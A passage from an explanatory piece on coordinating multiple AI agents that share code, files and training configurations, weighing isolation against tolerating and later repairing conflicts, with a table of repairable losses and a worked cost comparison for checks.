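The two positions overlap. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share something they can change, and accept that weaker protection may suit some tasks. Cursor already used isolation by giving each worker its own copy of the code. Lin suggests that methods from databases might improve Git and Cargo (a tool that builds Rust programs), because both make agents wait for shared locks. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the remaining conflicts are worth preventing.

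Cursor's experience is good evidence that strict correctness can be too expensive, but its browser was an easy case for tolerance. The company expected imperfect code and didn't intend the browser for outside users. Git kept earlier versions, and the compiler exposed many of the errors. Other losses are harder to repair:

| Loss | Can agents repair it later? |
|---|---|
| Conflicting or broken code in Git | usually, because the earlier versions survive |
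| An overwritten file that was never committed | only from a backup or another copy |
| A cancelled training job | yes, but the computing time since the last checkpoint is lost |
| A false experimental result | only if somebody notices and finds the work that relied on it |
| Deleted data with no backup | only if agents can produce or collect the data again |
| A sent email, a payment or a leaked password | no, although people can sometimes limit the damage |

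When collisions can be repaired, a laboratory can compare the time it would spend preventing them with the time it would lose to them. Suppose a check adds ten seconds to every edit. If one edit in 100 causes a collision that takes five minutes to repair, repairs take an average of three seconds per edit, so tolerating the collisions takes less time. But if one edit in 1,000 to a shared training configuration wastes 80 hours of computing, the average loss is almost five minutes per edit, and the check is clearly worthwhile even though collisions are ten times rarer.

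A laboratory can therefore use different rules for different resources. It might let agents make conflicting changes to a development branch and repair the code later, but require a version check for changes to shared configurations and a person's approval for deleting a dataset. Repairs depend on keeping old versions long enough. If backups are kept for a week and agents discover that a dataset was damaged a month ago, they may no longer have a correct copy to restore.
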